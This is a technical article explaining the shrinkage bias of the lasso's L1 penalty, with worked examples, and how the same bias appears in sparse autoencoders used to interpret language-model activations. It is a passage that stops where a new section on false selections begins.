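# Why the lasso shrinks coefficients, how statisticians corrected it, and which corrections reached sparse autoencoders

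## Sparse regression, sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The lasso fits linear models in which most coefficients are zero. It minimizes the usual least-squares criterion plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which is why people use it, but it also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Statisticians have proposed corrections for this shrinkage since the 1990s. In 2023 and 2024, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks encountered the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which are small networks, trained with the same penalty, that split a large network's internal activations into simpler parts.

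Sparse coding, a technique from signal processing and neuroscience, links regression to sparse autoencoders. The connection is easiest to see if we start from regression and change one thing at a time.

### Regression with few nonzero coefficients

Linear regression predicts a response from a weighted sum of predictors. With n observations and p predictors, the responses form a vector y of length n, and the predictors form the columns of a matrix X. The model is

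y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the p coefficients and ε is noise. Least squares picks the β that minimises ½‖y − Xβ‖², half the sum of squared errors (the ½ only tidies the algebra). Scaling every column of X to length one puts the coefficients on a common footing.

Least squares almost always gives every predictor a nonzero coefficient, even when only a few predictors matter. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Robert Tibshirani, 1996) gives two reasons why a data analyst might be unhappy with this. The first is interpretation, because people with many predictors want to know which few have the strongest effects. The second is accuracy, which requires some terms to explain.

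Imagine repeating an experiment many times with the same X and the same true β but fresh noise. An estimator, meaning any rule that turns data into a guess β̂ⱼ at the coefficient βⱼ, gives a different number each time. Its *bias* is the average of those numbers minus the true value. Its *variance* is their average squared distance from their own average. Its *mean squared error* is their average squared distance from the truth, and expanding the square gives

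mean squared error = bias² + variance.

When the linear model holds, least squares has no bias, so all its error is variance. Adding a little bias can reduce the total error if it removes a lot of variance. Suppose the least-squares estimate of a coefficient βⱼ has variance 1, and we always halve the estimate. The variance drops to ¼ and the bias becomes −βⱼ/2. If the true coefficient is 1, the mean squared error falls from 1 to ¼ + ¼ = ½. If it is 4, the error rises from 1 to 4 + ¼ = 4.25. Systematic error of this kind, where a penalty pulls nonzero coefficients towards zero, is called *shrinkage bias*. The example suggests that shrinking every coefficient by the same rule harms the estimates of large coefficients most.

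### Counting nonzeros, and the convex substitute

The direct way to ask for few nonzero coefficients is to count them. Writing ‖β‖₀ for the number of nonzero entries of β (the "L0 norm", although it is not a true norm), the problem is to minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₀.

The penalty strength λ sets how much each extra nonzero coefficient must improve the fit to be included. The set of nonzero coefficients is the *support*. In *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman point out that for a fixed support, the L0 penalty is constant and the best coefficients are given by least squares on the chosen columns. The L0 penalty therefore does not shrink the coefficients it keeps. The difficulty lies entirely in finding the support, because p predictors have 2^p possible supports, which is more than a trillion for p = 40. In 1996, Robert Tibshirani wrote that the exhaustive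 approach, best subset selection, was generally considered impractical beyond 30 predictors.

A better search algorithm does not remove the problem in general. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 1995 construction by Natarajan that turns a known hard puzzle into a sparse regression. Given m objects and a list of triplets of them, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triplets cover every object exactly once. In the regression, the response is a vector of m ones, and each triplet is a predictor with ones in its three positions and zeros elsewhere. If an exact cover exists, it fits the response perfectly with m/3 nonzero coefficients, and no other choice gives a lower penalised objective. A fast algorithm for every L0 problem would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that or expects to. For the penalised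 form, the proof covers penalty strengths between 0 and 3 (with the squared error not halved) and leaves larger ones open. The result also holds when the coefficients must be non-negative, the case that matters for sparse autoencoders.

This is a statement about worst cases. Tibshirani and Wasserman mention work from 2016 by Bertsimas and colleagues, who attack best subset selection with industrial optimisation software and in general obtain an approximate answer with a certified bound on how far off it is. Still, for large problems people want something cheaper, and the standard choice is to replace the count by the sum of absolute values, ‖β‖₁ = |β₁| + … + |βₚ|. That gives the lasso:

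minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

The lasso penalizes absolute values because q = 1 is the only exponent for which a penalty of the form |βⱼ|^q is convex and also produces exact zeros. The penalty can set coefficients exactly to zero only if q ≤ 1 and is convex only if q ≥ 1. Convexity makes the problem tractable because it guarantees that any local minimum is a global one.

The two-coefficient case shows why the lasso produces zeros. The lasso is equivalent to minimising the squared error subject to |β₁| + |β₂| ≤ t, for some t that depends on λ and the data. The allowed region is a diamond with its corners on the axes. The curves of equal squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is the first point where a growing ellipse touches the diamond. Often that point is a corner, where one coefficient is exactly zero. Ridge regression, an older method, limits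 β₁² + β₂² instead. Its region is a disc, which has no corners, so its solutions are almost never sparse.

Tibshirani compared the methods on simulated data with 20 observations and eight predictors, three of which had nonzero coefficients. The median mean squared error was 2.79 for least squares, 2.44 for best subset selection and 1.93 for the best-tuned version of the lasso. Subset selection picked exactly the right three predictors 24% of the time and the lasso only 2.5%, but the lasso's choice included all three 95.5% of the time, against 53.5% for subset selection. In this setting, the lasso tended to include irrelevant predictors but seldom missed a relevant one. The comparison also shows why it is useful to separate *selection*, deciding which coefficients are nonzero, from *estimation*, deciding how large they are. A method can do well at one and poorly at the other, and in the lasso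 a single number λ governs both.

### Sparse coding and dictionary learning

Researchers in signal processing reached the same objective from a different problem. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (first published in 1998), Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) wanted to write a signal, such as a short stretch of sound, as a sum of elementary waveforms. The available waveforms form a *dictionary*, and each one is an *atom*. The interesting dictionaries are *overcomplete*, meaning they have more atoms than the signal has entries, so infinitely many combinations reproduce the signal exactly. Basis pursuit chooses the combination whose coefficients have the smallest L1 norm, which a linear program can find. On a synthetic signal built from six atoms, it identified all six, whereas minimizing the sum of squared coefficients spread the signal over every atom that overlapped with one of the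 six.

For noisy signals Chen and colleagues relax the demand for exact reproduction and minimise ½‖y − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁. With Φ for X and α for β, this is the lasso. What differs is how people use it. A statistician usually has one dataset and wants to learn about its coefficients. In *sparse coding* there is a stream of inputs and one dictionary D, and every input x gets a regression of its own, whose coefficients z are the *code* of that input:

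minimise over z: ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Chen and colleagues warn against skipping the optimisation and using the inner product of x with each atom as its coefficient. Suppose two atoms of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and x equals the first atom. The inner products are 1 and 0.6, but the sparse description of x uses only the first atom. The second coefficient is nonzero only because the atoms overlap, and only a method that considers the atoms jointly can set it to zero.

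So far the dictionary D has been given in advance. *Dictionary learning* estimates it too, by choosing the D that minimises the average lasso objective over many inputs when each input has its best code. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) did this for natural images, to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to localised, oriented patterns. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) took up the overcomplete case, in which the learned vectors overlap.

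Learning the dictionary together with the codes makes the problem non-convex, but each is easier to find when the other is fixed. Classical algorithms such as MOD and K-SVD therefore alternate between computing codes for the current dictionary and updating the dictionary for the current codes. When the dictionary is learned, training could also drive the L1 penalty towards zero without making the codes sparser, because doubling every dictionary vector and halving every code halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing the dictionary vectors at unit length prevents this.

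### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) keeps the dictionary and the penalty and replaces the solver. In its basic form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, it has one hidden layer. An *encoder* maps an input x to a code, and a linear *decoder* maps the code to a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

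ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one hidden unit, or *latent*, and the matching column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to make ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small on average. (Gao and colleagues leave out the ½, so their penalty strength is twice the λ here.) The vectors b and c are learned offsets, like the intercept in a regression. Machine-learning researchers call them "bias vectors", but they are unrelated to the statistical bias of an estimator, and an SAE with every bias vector at zero can still have shrinkage bias.

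The encoder approximates in one pass what a lasso solver would compute by iteration. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, make the relation exact. A standard lasso algorithm, proximal gradient descent, alternates between a step that improves the fit and a step that accounts for the penalty. Start it at z = 0 with step size one. The first step gives Dᵀ(x − c), the inner products of the centred input with the dictionary vectors. The second, for non-negative codes, subtracts λ from each entry and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as soft thresholding. The outcome is

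z = ReLU(Dᵀ(x − c) − λ),

which is an SAE encoder with W = Dᵀ and b = −Dᵀc − λ. A solver would go on iterating. In the example of the two overlapping atoms, with c = 0 and λ = 0.2, this first pass leaves the second atom active at 0.4, and further iterations bring it to zero. An SAE stops after one pass but learns W and b freely instead of deriving them from D, which makes up for part of the difference.

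An SAE is faster than solving a sparse regression exactly for each token. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, on activations from the language model GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It enforces sparsity by a different rule from the L1 penalty, but for any SAE of that size, an exact solver would have to fit a regression with 16 million predictors for every token.

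Interpretability researchers want such codes because of the hypothesis that a language model's activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, each standing for a concept, and that any one token involves only a few concepts. If so, a sparse code over the right dictionary would list the concepts present and their strengths. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found latents specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrasing and Hebrew script. They also acknowledge that simpler methods trained on labelled examples can beat SAEs at steering a model's behaviour, so it remains an open question how faithfully latents match the model's own concepts.

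The following table lines up the terms.

| Sparse regression | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, with response vector y | One input x | The activation vector x of one token |
| Number of observations, n | Number of entries in x | Number of entries in x |
| Predictors, the columns of X | Dictionary vectors | Decoder columns |
| Coefficients β | Code z | Latent activations z |
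| Support | Atoms in use | Active latents |
| Intercept | Mean of the data, often subtracted beforehand | Decoder bias vector c |
| X comes with the data | D is fixed or learned | D is learned together with the encoder |
| A solver computes β | A solver computes z | One pass through the encoder computes z |

In the second row, which confuses people most often, a token corresponds to a whole dataset, and the coordinates of its activation vector are the observations in its regression. Training on more tokens therefore adds more regressions that share a dictionary, but doesn't make each regression larger. The match is also looser in places than the table shows. Most obviously, SAE activations can't be negative, although regression coefficients can.

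### Three coefficients to compare methods on

Orthogonal columns make the lasso and its relatives easy to work out by hand. Take three predictors whose columns have unit length and are orthogonal to each other, a penalty strength of λ = 1, and data for which the least-squares coefficients are 1.5, 2.5 and 4. Each of these numbers is then simply the inner product of y with one column, and the squared error separates:

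½‖y − Xβ‖² = constant + ½(1.5 − β₁)² + ½(2.5 − β₂)² + ½(4 − β₃)².

The L1 penalty also separates, so the lasso reduces to three problems with one unknown each. The first is to choose β₁ to minimise ½(1.5 − β₁)² + |β₁|. In an SAE, the same numbers describe a token whose activation vector has inner products 1.5, 2.5 and 4 with three orthogonal decoder columns. Least squares has no bias here, so its three coefficients serve as the reference. A method has shrinkage bias if its nonzero coefficients are below those of least squares on average.

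## Why the L1 penalty makes nonzero coefficients too small

In the running example, least squares gives 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and the lasso gives 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Every coefficient shrinks by 1, the penalty strength.

### One coefficient

Write a for the least-squares value of a coefficient. With orthogonal columns, the lasso picks the b that minimises

½(a − b)² + λ|b|.

With a = 4 and λ = 1, the squared error is smallest at b = 4. Lowering b from there by 0.1 adds ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 to the error term but takes 0.1 off the penalty. Because the error curve is flat at its minimum while the penalty has a constant slope, a small enough step from the least-squares value toward zero always lowers the total. Further steps of the same size add more to the error, because the curve gets steeper with distance. The total stops falling where the two slopes are equal in size, at a distance of λ from a.

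For positive b, the derivative of the objective is b − a + λ, which is zero at b = a − λ. This solution is valid only if it is itself positive, so it requires a > λ. For negative b the mirror image holds, with b = a + λ when a < −λ. If a lies between −λ and λ, the derivative is not zero anywhere, and the minimum sits at the kink of the absolute value. Starting from b = 0, a move to the right changes the objective at the rate λ − a and a move to the left at the rate λ + a, and neither is negative. The three cases together are *soft thresholding*:

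b = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0).

The rule is older than the lasso. Robert Tibshirani noted in 1996 that Donoho and Johnstone had already applied it to wavelet coefficients. He also credited 1992 work by Donoho and colleagues with linking it to the L1 penalty for non-negative parameters.

The L1 penalty shrinks each nonzero coefficient by the same amount, so weak coefficients lose the largest share of their value. Ridge regression, which uses the penalty λ‖β‖², instead shrinks all coefficients by the same proportion when the columns are orthogonal. Tibshirani and Wasserman give its solution in this case as a/(1 + 2λ), so at λ = 1 it divides every coefficient by three.

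| Least squares | Lasso | Share lost | Ridge | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 0.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 1.33 | 67% |

Unlike ridge, the lasso distorts the ratios between coefficients. The largest coefficient is 2.7 times the smallest under least squares and six times the smallest under the lasso.

Both columns follow from the fact that the gap between a and b equals the slope of the penalty at b. The L1 penalty has slope λ at every positive b, so the gap is λ however large b is. The ridge penalty has slope 2λb, which grows with the coefficient and vanishes at zero, so ridge shrinks large coefficients most and never sets a small one to exactly zero. The L0 penalty is flat everywhere except at zero, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps.

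The slope argument also shows that no other convex penalty with the same threshold shrinks the nonzero coefficients less. To set all values up to λ to zero, a penalty must rise from zero with slope λ. The slope of a convex function never falls as b grows, so a convex penalty with this threshold reduces every nonzero coefficient by at least λ. The L1 penalty is the only one that reduces them all by exactly λ.

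Over repeated datasets, the least squares estimate equals the true coefficient on average, so the lasso estimate has a bias of −λ when the least squares estimate is always well above λ. The bias is smaller in size for smaller coefficients. It never exceeds λ in size, because soft thresholding never moves an estimate by more than λ. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the average lasso estimate of a positive coefficient can't be negative, so the bias is never larger than the coefficient itself, and a coefficient of zero has no bias.

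### Correlated predictors

With overlapping columns, the lasso no longer treats each coefficient separately, but the optimality condition keeps its form. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, writes it in terms of the residual y − Xβ̂, the part of the response that the fit leaves unexplained:

Xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂) = λ sign(β̂ⱼ) if β̂ⱼ ≠ 0, and |Xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂)| ≤ λ if β̂ⱼ = 0.

Least squares leaves a residual orthogonal to every column it uses. The lasso stops before reaching that point, leaving a residual whose inner product with each selected column has size λ.

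Let S be the support, X_S the selected columns and s the signs of their coefficients. Solving the condition for the selected coefficients gives

β̂_S = (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_Sᵀy − λ(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s.

The first term is the least-squares fit on the selected columns alone, and the penalty subtracts the second term from it. The formula describes the solution but can't be used to find it, because S and s on the right-hand side depend on the solution. It also requires X_SᵀX_S to be invertible. Ryan Tibshirani shows that if the entries of X come from a continuous distribution, then with probability one this matrix is invertible and the lasso solution is unique, even when there are more predictors than observations.

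For orthogonal columns, X_SᵀX_S is the identity matrix and each coefficient shrinks by λ, as before. If two selected columns have correlation ρ (their inner product, when the columns are centred and have unit length), the shrinkage also depends on the signs of their coefficients. Each coefficient shrinks by λ/(1 + ρ) if the signs match and by λ/(1 − ρ) if they differ. With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 1, that is 0.625 for matching signs and 2.5 for opposite signs. When two positively correlated columns have coefficients of the same sign, their contributions add up to a long vector, so shrinking both coefficients quickly worsens the fit and the shrinkage stops early. With opposite signs, the contributions largely cancel, and shrinking both coefficients hardly changes the fit.

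Either way, the two coefficients shrink by equal amounts as long as both stay nonzero. Robert Tibshirani pointed this out in the original lasso paper and contrasted it with ridge regression, where the amount each coefficient shrinks depends on the correlation, and one can even rise a little as the constraint tightens.

With three predictors, a lasso coefficient can rise too. Suppose predictor 1 has a correlation of 0.6 with predictor 2 and 0.6 with predictor 3, while predictors 2 and 3 are uncorrelated. The least-squares coefficients are 2, 2 and 2, and λ = 0.5. The formula gives

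(2, 2, 2) − 0.5 × (−0.71, 1.43, 1.43) ≈ (2.36, 1.29, 1.29).

The first coefficient has grown because raising it allows the other two to fall by more in total, with little increase in error. Raising coefficient 1 by δ and lowering each of the others by 0.6δ reduces the sum of the coefficients by 0.2δ. Starting from least squares, this change increases the error term by only ½ × 0.28δ², because predictor 1 can replace part of what the other two contribute. The best compromise is δ = 0.2λ/0.28 ≈ 0.36, which is exactly the rise in coefficient 1. This lowers coefficients 2 and 3 by 0.21 each, in addition to the 0.5 they would have lost if the predictors did not overlap.

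The L1 norm still falls, from 6 to 4.93. It must, because least squares on the selected columns has the smallest squared error that those columns allow. If its L1 norm were also no larger than the lasso's, it would have a lower value of the lasso objective than the lasso solution, which is impossible because the lasso solution minimizes that objective. Tibshirani and Wasserman prove the same result from the formula and conclude that calling the second term a shrinkage term is "(perhaps) justified", even though it does not shrink every coefficient.

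The lasso can even change a coefficient's sign. If the least-squares coefficients are −0.1, 2 and 2 and everything else stays the same, the lasso gives about 0.26, 1.29 and 1.29, so the first coefficient goes from negative to positive. Robert Tibshirani showed geometrically that this cannot happen with two predictors but can with three or more if they are at least moderately correlated.

Correlation also affects which least-squares fit one should compare the lasso with. In Tibshirani's data on prostate cancer patients, the lasso and best subset selection picked the same three of eight predictors: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Best subset selection tended to give them larger coefficients than the full least-squares fit did. He describes this as common with positively correlated predictors, since those kept account for some of the effect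 of those removed. The lasso gave them smaller coefficients than the full fit. Its shrinkage therefore looks larger against least squares on the same three predictors than against the full fit.

The formula also applies to sparse coding, with dictionary vectors in place of predictors. Adding λ back to every active latent would undo the shrinkage exactly if the active dictionary vectors were orthogonal, but it doesn't work in general. In the three-predictor example, it would move the first coefficient further from its least-squares value.

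### One feature in a sparse autoencoder

The calculation for a single coefficient applies almost unchanged to an SAE. Suppose the network has a *feature*, a unit vector u that represents some concept, and a token contains only this feature, with strength g, so its activation vector is x = gu. Suppose also that the SAE has already learned u as one of its decoder columns. The only unknown is then the size of the latent activation a.

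SAE researchers often write the training loss as

‖x − x̂‖²/d + c‖z‖₁,

where d is the number of entries in x and c is the penalty coefficient. For the single feature this becomes (g − a)²/d + ca. Its derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a)/d + c, and setting that to zero gives

a = g − cd/2.

If g is below cd/2, the best non-negative activation is zero, so the SAE drops the feature. This is soft thresholding again, because multiplying the loss by d/2 gives ½(g − a)² + (cd/2)a, the lasso objective for one coefficient with λ = cd/2.

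The factors d and ½ come from how the loss is scaled. The d appears because the loss averages the squared error over the entries of x but sums the penalty over latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a Transformer Circuits Thread article that set the pattern for much later work on SAEs, mentions this mix of average and sum in its own loss. The ½ appears because the loss does not halve the squared error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) neither averages nor halves the squared error, so its version has the ½ without the d. In its example, an SAE with one latent and a penalty coefficient of 1 reconstructs an input of 1 as ½.

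These conventions matter when comparing penalty coefficients across papers. With the averaged error and c = 0.002, a lone feature loses about 0.5 when the activation vectors have 512 entries, and about 4.1 when they have 4,096. The scale of the activations matters too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) recommends rescaling the data so that the average activation vector has length √d, to make a given penalty coefficient mean the same for models of different sizes.

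The result does not depend on how often the feature occurs. A feature present in a fraction p of all tokens contributes p times the same loss, and multiplying the loss by p does not move its minimum. In trained SAEs, however, frequency does matter. The derivation also assumes that no other latent overlaps with this one. When several overlapping latents are active, the formula for correlated predictors is a better guide, but it describes an exact lasso solution, which an encoder only approximates.

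### How much trained SAEs shrink

Measurements on Pythia-70m, an open language model with 70 million parameters, show roughly how large the effect is. The SAEs had 2,048 latents for activation vectors with 512 entries, a penalty coefficient of 0.002, and an average of 13 to 81 active latents per token, depending on the layer. By the formula above, an isolated feature should lose about 0.5 in these SAEs.

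The average ratios of reconstruction length to input length for the six layers, in order, were 0.89, 0.87, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87 and just over 0.99. Retraining the decoder without the penalty raised the first five to between 0.92 and 0.98, which suggests that the penalty caused a good part of the gap. The last layer's ratio is harder to explain. Larger activations in that layer would explain it, because a constant loss is a smaller share of a larger activation, but the ratios alone are not enough to confirm this.

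A ratio below one is also weaker evidence of shrinkage than it looks, because an SAE that misses features will fall short of one even if it measures the features it detects perfectly. In the running example, keeping only the coefficients 2.5 and 4 at their full least-squares values gives a reconstruction 95% as long as the input. Neither coefficient has shrunk, but one component is missing. The lasso's reconstruction is 69% as long as the input.

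Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that separates the two effects better. They ask by what single factor one should multiply all reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs, and call the inverse of this factor the *relative reconstruction bias*, γ. Written out,

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂ᵀx).

A γ below one indicates shrinkage. If the reconstruction is a least-squares fit on the active latents, the two averages are equal and γ is exactly one, no matter how many features are missing. In the running example, γ is 1 for the two unshrunk coefficients and 0.70 for the lasso.

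Shrinkage is hard to remove even when γ is known, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each nonzero coefficient, and dividing them all by one number does not restore it. For example, dividing the lasso coefficients 0.5, 1.5 and 3 by γ = 0.70 gives about 0.72, 2.15 and 4.30. The largest is now too large, and the other two are still too small.

### Why the decoder norm has to stay fixed

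All of this assumes decoder columns of unit length, the constraint that stops training from lowering the penalty by mere rescaling. The one-feature example makes it possible to say what happens to the shrinkage without it. Let the decoder column have length r, so that an activation of a contributes b = ra to the reconstruction. In the halved form of the loss, the SAE then minimises

½(g − b)² + (λ/r)b,

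and the solution is b = g − λ/r, or zero if g is below λ/r. A longer column acts like a weaker penalty. With r = 10 and λ = 1, the contributions in the running example would be 1.4, 2.4 and 3.9, much closer to least squares than the lasso's 0.5, 1.5 and 3. But the threshold has fallen from 1 to 0.1 as well, so the penalty now removes hardly any of the weak activations that it exists to remove. As r grows, both the shrinkage and the pressure towards sparsity disappear. The constraint therefore doesn't cause the shrinkage in any interesting sense. It keeps λ at the value that the researcher chose.

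Bricken and colleagues held every decoder column at length one, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues did the same for their standard SAEs. Anthropic dropped the constraint in April 2024 and instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column:

λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the column of latent i. Doubling a column and halving its activation leaves this sum unchanged, so nothing is gained by rescaling. After training, Anthropic's researchers convert the result into an SAE with unit columns that makes identical predictions, by dividing each decoder column by its length and multiplying the matching encoder weights and offset by the same number. They considered this the most important change to their 2023 recipe, but it makes no difference to shrinkage bias, because the penalty on what each latent contributes to the reconstruction is the same as with unit columns. The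 same update lists shrinkage among the things still to improve. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues later described a newer Anthropic setup, which has a learned threshold for every latent and draws on techniques that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in 2024.

### The penalty and the ReLU

A ReLU passes every positive number unchanged, so if the encoder computes 4 for some latent before the ReLU, the activation is 4. The ReLU therefore doesn't cause the shrinkage, even though it closely resembles soft thresholding.

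The subtraction takes place earlier, in the weights and offsets the encoder learns. For a single feature of varying strength, an encoder that computes uᵀx − λ and then applies a ReLU produces the best activation under the L1 loss for every token. Training with the penalty therefore favours an offset of −λ. Without the penalty, it would favour an offset of zero, and a feature of strength 4 would come out as 4. Zhu and colleagues describe the same limit, in which the shifted ReLU of soft thresholding becomes the ordinary ReLU as λ goes to zero.

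The ReLU can also cause errors that look like shrinkage from the L1 penalty. Suppose a latent should output zero for inner products of up to 0.6, which come from an overlapping feature. Along a given encoder direction, a ReLU can do this only with a negative offset, which also lowers the activation when the right feature is present. Larger encoder weights can correct this at only one strength. If they are scaled so that a feature of strength 2 gives an activation of 2, a feature of strength 1 gives 0.57 and one of strength 4 gives 4.86. Bricken and colleagues found that trained encoders reduce the problem by tilting the encoder vectors of similar features away from each other. With many more latents than dimensions, some interference will remain, but the resulting errors go in both directions, whereas the L1 penalty lowers the activation of an isolated feature at every strength.

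Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the shrinkage by separating the encoder's two tasks, detecting which features are present and estimating their strengths. Detection needs some pressure towards zero to keep the code sparse. But the L1 penalty applies the same pressure to a latent that is clearly active, where a slightly lower activation reduces the loss without making the code sparser.

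## When shrinkage harms and when it helps

The L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient it keeps by λ. This usually improves the estimate when a coefficient is mostly noise, but only adds error when the coefficient is far above the noise.

### The risk of thresholding one coefficient

Take a single coefficient β whose least-squares estimate a carries normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. *Hard thresholding* sets values below λ to zero, as soft thresholding does, but leaves the rest alone. The mean squared error of such a rule, as a function of the true β, is its *risk*. Least squares has a risk of 1 whatever β is. The risks of the other two follow from the normal distribution, here for a mild threshold and a strict one:

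| True β | Least squares | Soft, λ = 1 | Hard, λ = 1 | Soft, λ = 3.7 | Hard, λ = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.59 | 1.24 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3.7 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.02 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 14.8 | 1.00 |

At the mild threshold, shrinkage helps when β is small. At β = 0, soft thresholding cuts the least-squares risk by 85%, compared with 20% for hard thresholding, because hard thresholding keeps the full size of any noise value that exceeds the threshold, while soft thresholding keeps only the excess over λ. Soft thresholding has lower risk than least squares until β reaches about 1.3 noise standard deviations. As β grows further, its risk rises toward 2, the sum of a variance of 1 and a squared bias of 1.

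Whether the lasso has a lower error than least squares depends on how many of the true coefficients are zero. If the true coefficients in the running example are 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and the noise has standard deviation 1, least squares has a total expected squared error of 3, and the lasso with λ = 1 has 5.0. Each additional predictor whose true coefficient is zero adds 1 to the least-squares error but only 0.15 to the lasso's. With three such predictors, the lasso has the lower error, 5.5 compared with 6.0.

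The strict threshold comes from work on wavelets. Donoho and Johnstone proposed soft thresholding n noisy coefficients at σ√(2 log n), the *universal threshold*, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The largest of n pure-noise values rarely exceeds this threshold by much. For n = 1,000 the threshold is about 3.7σ, and in roughly four out of five datasets, none of the 1,000 pure-noise coefficients exceeds it.

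Soft thresholding at 3.7σ gives each large coefficient a bias of −3.7σ, which adds a squared bias of about 14σ² to its variance of σ². Hard thresholding leaves only the variance. Soft thresholding still has a lower total error than least squares as long as no more than 67 of the 1,000 coefficients are large and the rest are zero. But if even one of the 1,000 is large, hard thresholding has a lower total error than soft thresholding. Both rules do badly on coefficients near the threshold, because they often delete a coefficient that is several times the size of the noise.

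In *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, Donoho gives two reasons to choose the soft rule, both about recovering a function from noisy samples. With high probability, the soft-thresholded reconstruction is at least as smooth as the true function, by a wide variety of smoothness measures. It also comes nearly as close to the truth in mean square as any estimator can, uniformly over broad classes of functions. Both guarantees concern the function as a whole, so they allow a large error on any one coefficient.

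Robert Tibshirani preferred a continuous rule in regression for a related reason. Best subset selection either keeps a predictor or drops it, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model, which can make predictions worse. If a least-squares coefficient moves from 0.99 to 1.01, a hard threshold of 1 changes the estimate from 0 to 1.01, while a soft threshold of 1 changes it from 0 to 0.01.

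### One penalty strength for selection and estimation

The comparison so far took λ as given. In practice, people usually choose it by cross-validation, which holds out part of the data and picks the λ whose fitted model best predicts the held-out part. This is sensible for prediction, but it tends to select too many predictors.

Suppose that in the running example, where the least-squares coefficients are 1.5, 2.5 and 4, the first predictor is irrelevant and the other two coefficients are exactly right. The lasso drops the first predictor only if λ is at least 1.5, and λ = 1.5 lowers the other two coefficients to 1 and 2.5, for a total squared error of 4.5. The error is smallest at λ = 0.5, which gives coefficients of 1, 2 and 3.5 and an error of 1.5 but keeps the irrelevant predictor. Selecting the right predictors therefore triples the minimum error, and even least squares does better,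 with an error of 2.25. A hard threshold of 2 would remove the first predictor and leave the other two coefficients exactly right.

Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006) proved this in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*. In their simplest case, only one of d orthogonal predictors matters. To exclude all the others, λ must be at least M, the largest absolute value among their least-squares coefficients. Lowering λ slightly below M lets in one noise predictor with a tiny coefficient. This adds an even smaller squared error, while the relevant coefficient's bias falls in direct proportion to the change in λ. The λ that minimizes squared error is therefore below M, so the lasso tuned this way keeps at least one irrelevant predictor.

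The one exception is when the noise pushes the relevant coefficient up by at least M. The lasso then has an excess to remove, and the λ that removes it exactly also excludes every other predictor. By symmetry, this has probability 1/(2d), or 5% for ten predictors, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the true coefficient. Poor tuning doesn't explain the result, because Leng and colleagues choose the λ that minimises the actual error, which nobody can compute without knowing the true β.

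Their simulations support this. With four uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients were 3, 1.5, 0 and 0, the lasso chose the right model in 15 of 100 datasets, whether each had 40 observations or 4,000. In both cases, its squared error was still about two thirds that of least squares. Leng and colleagues ask readers not to take this as a criticism of the lasso, because prediction accuracy is what matters in most applications. That seems fair, but it doesn't help someone who treats the selected predictors as a finding.

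The problem gets worse with many predictors. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, considered a response that depends on one predictor, with a growing number of other predictors that are independent noise. Under the λ that predicts best, the probability of selecting the wrong set tends to 1 as the sample grows. A larger λ can select consistently, meaning that the probability of finding the right set tends to 1. When the squared error is averaged over n observations, estimates converge at the usual rate if λ falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but consistent selection among many predictors requires λ to fall more slowly.

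Prediction-based tuning doesn't always cause this conflict. Meinshausen and Bühlmann cite Shao's result that cross-validation selects consistently with the L0 penalty, which doesn't shrink the coefficients it keeps, under certain conditions on the size of the validation set. For the lasso, *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) also treats the orthogonal case as the easiest way to understand the conflict. *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models* (2023) proves that the cross-validated lasso is inconsistent by studying the prediction-optimal penalty to which cross-validation converges.

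### False selections from the unexplained remainder

The lasso can select irrelevant predictors even when there is no noise and λ is the best possible for selection. This happens because shrinkage leaves part of the signal in the residual, and the lasso can use other predictors to fit that part.

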